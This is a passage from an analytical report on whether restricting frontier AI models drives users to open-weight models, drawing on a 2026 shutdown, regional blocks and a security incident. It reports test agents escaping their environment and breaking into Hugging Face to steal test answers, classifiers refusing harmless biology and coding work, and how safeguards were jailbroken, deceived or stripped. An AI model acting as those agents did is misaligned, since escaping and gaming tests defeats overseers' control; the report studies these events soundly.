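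The last row is the best test of Lambert's argument. If attacks on old, unrepaired systems also stay rare through 2027, repairs made during the delay can't explain the low number of attacks.

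## Whether restrictions push users toward open models

Restrictions might also increase misuse overall. If a developer or government blocks some users or makes their work harder, some of them may move to open-weight models, which have weaker safeguards. There is good evidence that restrictions inconvenience people and that open models' safeguards are weaker. It is much harder to show that the inconvenience makes people move, or that the people who move are the dangerous ones.

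### The shutdown of June 2026

The best test so far came when a government order made one of the world's strongest models unavailable to everyone for 19 days. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Xander Davies of AISI wrote that day that his team had built a jailbreak in only a few hours that got harmful answers to single questions. After two more days of testing, it sometimes worked for several steps of an attack.

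A report from Amazon seems to have alarmed the government more. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary about the findings. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the White House had asked Dario Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined.

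The US order barring foreign nationals reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and the company switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company said that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases, but it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe ones under a clear legal process. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

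The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in the UK had lost access overnight. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Access came back in stages, and users were still inconvenienced after the shutdown ended. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies return to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. Some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. At first, subscribers could also use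 only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

### What users did

Within days of the order, there were predictions that users would move to open models. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, who expected the order to "push scale for Chinese open-source models". Shares in Z.ai, which had a new open model to sell, rose by over 30 per cent on the Monday after the order, and the company posted that a handful of rules should not be able to take frontier AI away from people. The research firm Forrester expected Anthropic to lose little, because few companies could have built Fable 5 into their systems in three days.

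The most careful measurement supports Forrester. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days. When a developer submits a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code), Anthropic's coding tool can add a line naming the model used. Before the shutdown, 82.3 per cent of the developers' pull requests that credited Claude named Fable 5. During it, 74.6 per cent named Opus 4.8. Most of the displaced work that Hua could see went to another closed Anthropic model.

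This count misses anyone who switched to another company's models, because it covers only work credited to Claude. But Hua also collected all the developers' other pull requests. Claude's share of the total was 6.7 per cent during the shutdown, the same as before Fable 5 came out. If many developers had switched, that share should have fallen below its old level. The test is rough because it would miss a small shift, and the other 93 per cent of pull requests don't show which model helped, if any did.

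The developers also had little reason to leave, because Opus 4.8 was good enough for most of what they were doing. They opened about as many pull requests during the shutdown as before it. The share of pull requests accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, a difference that chance alone could explain.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, says that GLM-5.2 took most of the share Anthropic lost on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models.

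| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | down 1.5 points |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | down 6.8 points |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | down 3.2 points |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | up 2.8 points |
| GLM | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | up 6.7 points |
| All traffic, trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | up 8 trillion |

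The table doesn't show that the shutdown caused this. Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points from its peak, but only 1.5 from the week before Fable 5 existed, and its traffic was about a fifth higher at the end of June than in that first week. DeepSeek and Google each lost more share over the month than Anthropic did, although the order affected neither of them. The zeros for GLM are misleading, since the post's daily figures suggest that the row counts only GLM-5.2, while the older GLM-5.1 already had nearly 2 per cent of traffic.

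Those daily figures allow a better test, because people who lost Fable 5 and wanted an open model could have switched to GLM-5.1 at once. Before the shutdown, customers sent GLM-5.1 about 63 billion tokens a day. Its traffic fell to 42 billion on the Saturday after the order and 36 billion on the Sunday, then recovered only to 50 billion on the Monday. GLM traffic jumped on the Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 arrived on the marketplace. Some people may have been waiting for that model because of the shutdown, and others may have chosen DeepSeek, but the timing of the jump fits the launch of a better model more closely than the loss of Fable 5.

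Vercel, a company that routes requests from business software to AI models, has data for a longer period. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight developers' share of all tokens on its service rose from 11 per cent in April to 29 per cent in June. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the share reached 36 per cent in July, after Fable 5 had returned. Anthropic's share fell by only two points between June and July, to 30 per cent. Google's fell from nearly 40 per cent in April to 11 per cent in July, although no government had restricted its models.

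Vercel also found that Fable 5's daily traffic returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but that nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Vercel concludes that the work returned and the customers were different, which doesn't follow from these figures. If 100 teams tried the model during its first four days, and all of them came back in July along with 900 others, nine in ten July users would be new even though nobody had left. To show how many left, Vercel would have to report what share of the June teams returned and what the rest used instead.

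Download counts are less useful than traffic data for this question. A company may download a model once for thousands of employees, and a person who uses an open model through OpenRouter never downloads it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes more generally that researchers have trouble tracking how open models spread and what people do with them.

### Other reasons to switch

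Price is the most obvious alternative explanation. A million tokens of output cost $50 with Fable 5 and $3.48 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In July, Fable 5 came behind both Opus 4.8 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 in figures from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. Willison, who quotes the figures, thinks Fable 5's cost made it less popular. Customers may also use cheap models for different work. Open-weight developers had 29 per cent of Vercel's tokens in June but less than 4 per cent of the spending. Vercel says its customers choose the class of model a task needs before they compare prices, so a company that uses DeepSeek to write summaries in bulk may never have considered Fable 5 for the job.

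However, *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that many customers will pay more for a clearly better model, while hobbyists are much more sensitive to price.

Fortune (2026) lists reasons besides price for businesses to choose open models: the freedom to train the model further, more control, and assurance that nobody will use their data to build a competing product. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share using services that give access to open and Chinese models grew from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July. That rise is modest, and the shutdown covered less than three weeks of the period.

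Open models were also getting better. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe that summer as open models' breakout period. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the group's combination of four tests, although the group's staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. A good new model can win users even when no restriction is in place. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 per cent in two months, according to RAND figures quoted in *Quantitative Analysis*. That is a larger jump than GLM-5.2 made in June.

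Closed models can lose share without users leaving them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly use of the top American laboratories' closed models on OpenRouter grew from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens after R1's release, while use of open models grew even faster.

The strongest case for a lasting effect of the shutdown concerns governments and large organisations, which take more than a few weeks to change suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a frontier developer keep open-weight models as a hedge, because the United States has shown that it can withdraw access in days. A hospital that follows this advice might choose an open model in 2027 because of the June 2026 shutdown, and that decision would not appear in traffic data from summer 2026.

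### Blocks by region

Longer restrictions give people more time to react. OpenAI and Anthropic have for years refused to serve some countries, including China, and users there have often found ways to keep using the companies' models.

*Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT in scientific preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review). The study trained a classifier on abstracts before and after ChatGPT had polished them, so that it could detect words ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve". By August 2023, about 12.6 per cent of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7 per cent higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer the service. The gap appeared before China had a major legal alternative. It could be partly because scientists who don't write in English every day have more use for such a tool, but the pattern also held among Asian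 countries where English is not an official language. At the least, the block did not keep scientists in those countries from using ChatGPT.

In 2024 OpenAI began enforcing its API rules in China. ChinaTalk's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* explains that this mostly affected developers whose apps ran on ChatGPT and Chinese companies that trained their own models on its answers. Jiang's *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs* reports that on the day of the cut-off, developers were using third-party providers and virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, while they planned their switch to Chinese models.

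Chinese companies competed for these customers. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai) each offered them 50 million free tokens, and Alibaba offered 22 million. Microsoft said that customers in Hong Kong could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud service. The block gave local competitors an opening, but they were offering hosted services, so a customer who accepted an offer did not necessarily end up with an open-weight model.

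Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which firms from restricted regions kept their access by setting up subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 the company extended its ban to companies controlled from those regions, wherever they operate.

Users can also get around regional restrictions through resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a shadow market that sells discounted access to frontier models without regional limits, where some sellers misstate which model the customer is getting. When the model is real, its developer cannot identify the final user, because its records show only the reseller's account. A regional block can therefore weaken monitoring even when nobody moves to an open model.

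These cases show that some users get around a block and others switch suppliers, but not what proportion does each. Only switching can move users to open models, which have weaker safeguards.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, moved to an open model in July 2026, and its reason is documented rather than inferred from traffic. On 16 July the company announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and keys, and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend.

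The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack. It first tried frontier models from commercial providers. This required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen passwords left the company.

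Five days later, OpenAI (2026) explained that its own escaped test agents were responsible for this break-in. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, and OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test. They escaped through an unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. The attack therefore came from closed models without their usual safeguards, and the safeguards on other closed models hindered the defender.

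People drew different lessons from this. Sacks wrote that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Sherman (2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*) argues that an American ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the tools that had refused to help.

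Hugging Face said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for vetted security teams, which should prevent the same refusals next time. But Hugging Face joined after the attack, and a team responding to an attack over a weekend needs to have been approved beforehand. Trusted access also would not keep stolen passwords inside the company, which is a separate reason to use a local model.

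The incident is good evidence that safeguards can lead a defender to switch to an open model, but not that such switches are dangerous, since this one helped stop an attack. It also doesn't show how often they happen. Hugging Face already specialised in open models and, unlike a typical hospital, had the staff and servers to run a very large one within days.

### When a move adds risk

Ordinary users add little risk when they switch to open models. Someone who summarises contracts with GLM-5.2 isn't going to ask it for an exploit, so its weak safeguards hardly matter. Their money might help open-weight developers build the next model, but the effect is probably small so far, because they received less than 9 per cent of spending on Vercel even in July.

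Attackers are a different case because closed developers can monitor how their models are used. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 to spy on about 30 organisations. The group told the model it was doing defensive testing, and the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The safeguards failed to stop this at first, but Anthropic detected and exposed the campaign. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, no AI company would have had records to examine.

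Open models' safeguards are also easier to remove. Anyone who runs such a model can leave out the filters its developer published with it, and removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost only about $1,200. Even without tampering, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks in the British and American tests. The difference from closed models is smaller for people who rent an open model from a hosting company that watches for abuse.

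Even so, a restriction that sends attackers to open models does not necessarily increase harm. Consider attackers who would use a closed model if they could. Let them do harm $c$ with it, $o$ with an open model and $n$ with neither, and let $m$ be the share who move to an open model when they lose the closed one. Provided that $o$ is greater than $n$, the restriction makes things worse only if

$$m > \frac{c-n}{o-n}.$$

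Suppose the harm is 2 if attackers use neither model, 6 if they use the closed one and 8 if they use the open one, because nobody monitors its use. Restricting the closed model then increases harm if more than two thirds of the attackers switch to the open one. For comparison, 61 per cent of sophisticated attackers find a substitute of some kind within a year in Commey's baseline. But if the open model is less capable and the harm with it is only 5, the restriction reduces harm even if every attacker switches.

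The effect on harm therefore depends mainly on whether the lack of monitoring helps an attacker more than the weaker model hinders them. In June 2026, open models were well behind at building exploits, so the restriction probably still reduced harm from skilled work. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges, and monitoring would have been the main remaining difference.

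Attackers have a much stronger reason to switch to open models when every closed model refuses their requests than when one model is withheld. When Fable 5 disappeared, attackers could still try Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, where the developers could watch them. A developer could keep attackers who face refusals everywhere only by answering their requests, which would defeat the purpose of the safeguards. It can more easily keep defenders, by vetting them in advance and refusing fewer harmless requests.

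### How to isolate the effect of a restriction

Hua's study compares the 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, so that anything affecting both groups cancels out. Hua used this comparison to study how much work people finished. A service such as OpenRouter or Vercel could use the same comparison to study switching, because its logs record each customer's use of every company's models.

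Suppose, as an invented example, that the share of tokens Fable 5 users sent to open models rose 12 points during the shutdown, from 20 to 32 per cent, while the other customers' share rose 9 points, from 20 to 29 per cent. The shutdown would then account for three points of the Fable 5 users' increase, and price cuts, new models and everything else the groups had in common would account for the other nine.

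People who try a new model in its first three days may also be the first to try other new models, so they could have moved to GLM-5.2 faster than the control group even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale. The launch of Kimi K3 in July can help test this, because Fable 5 was available by then. If the same early adopters' shift to Kimi K3 was three points larger than everyone else's, the apparent effect of the shutdown would disappear. Another useful test is whether they reduced their use of open models after 1 July.

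A different comparison could measure the effect of safeguards. A classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks those above a cut-off. Customers whose requests score just above the cut-off should be very similar to those whose requests score just below it, apart from the refusal. If the refused customers used open models more than the others over the following month, the refusal would be the likely reason. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests, so there should be plenty of cases near the cut-off. The developer would have to share its scores, under strict privacy rules, with a service that can see which models customers use next.

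Both designs would work best for ordinary users and for defenders who keep the same account. Attackers can open new accounts under other names, or download a model and disappear from the records. The closest available evidence on attackers would come from investigators who recover their tools, as police sometimes do when they seize a server, and can see which models those tools were set up to use before and after a restriction.
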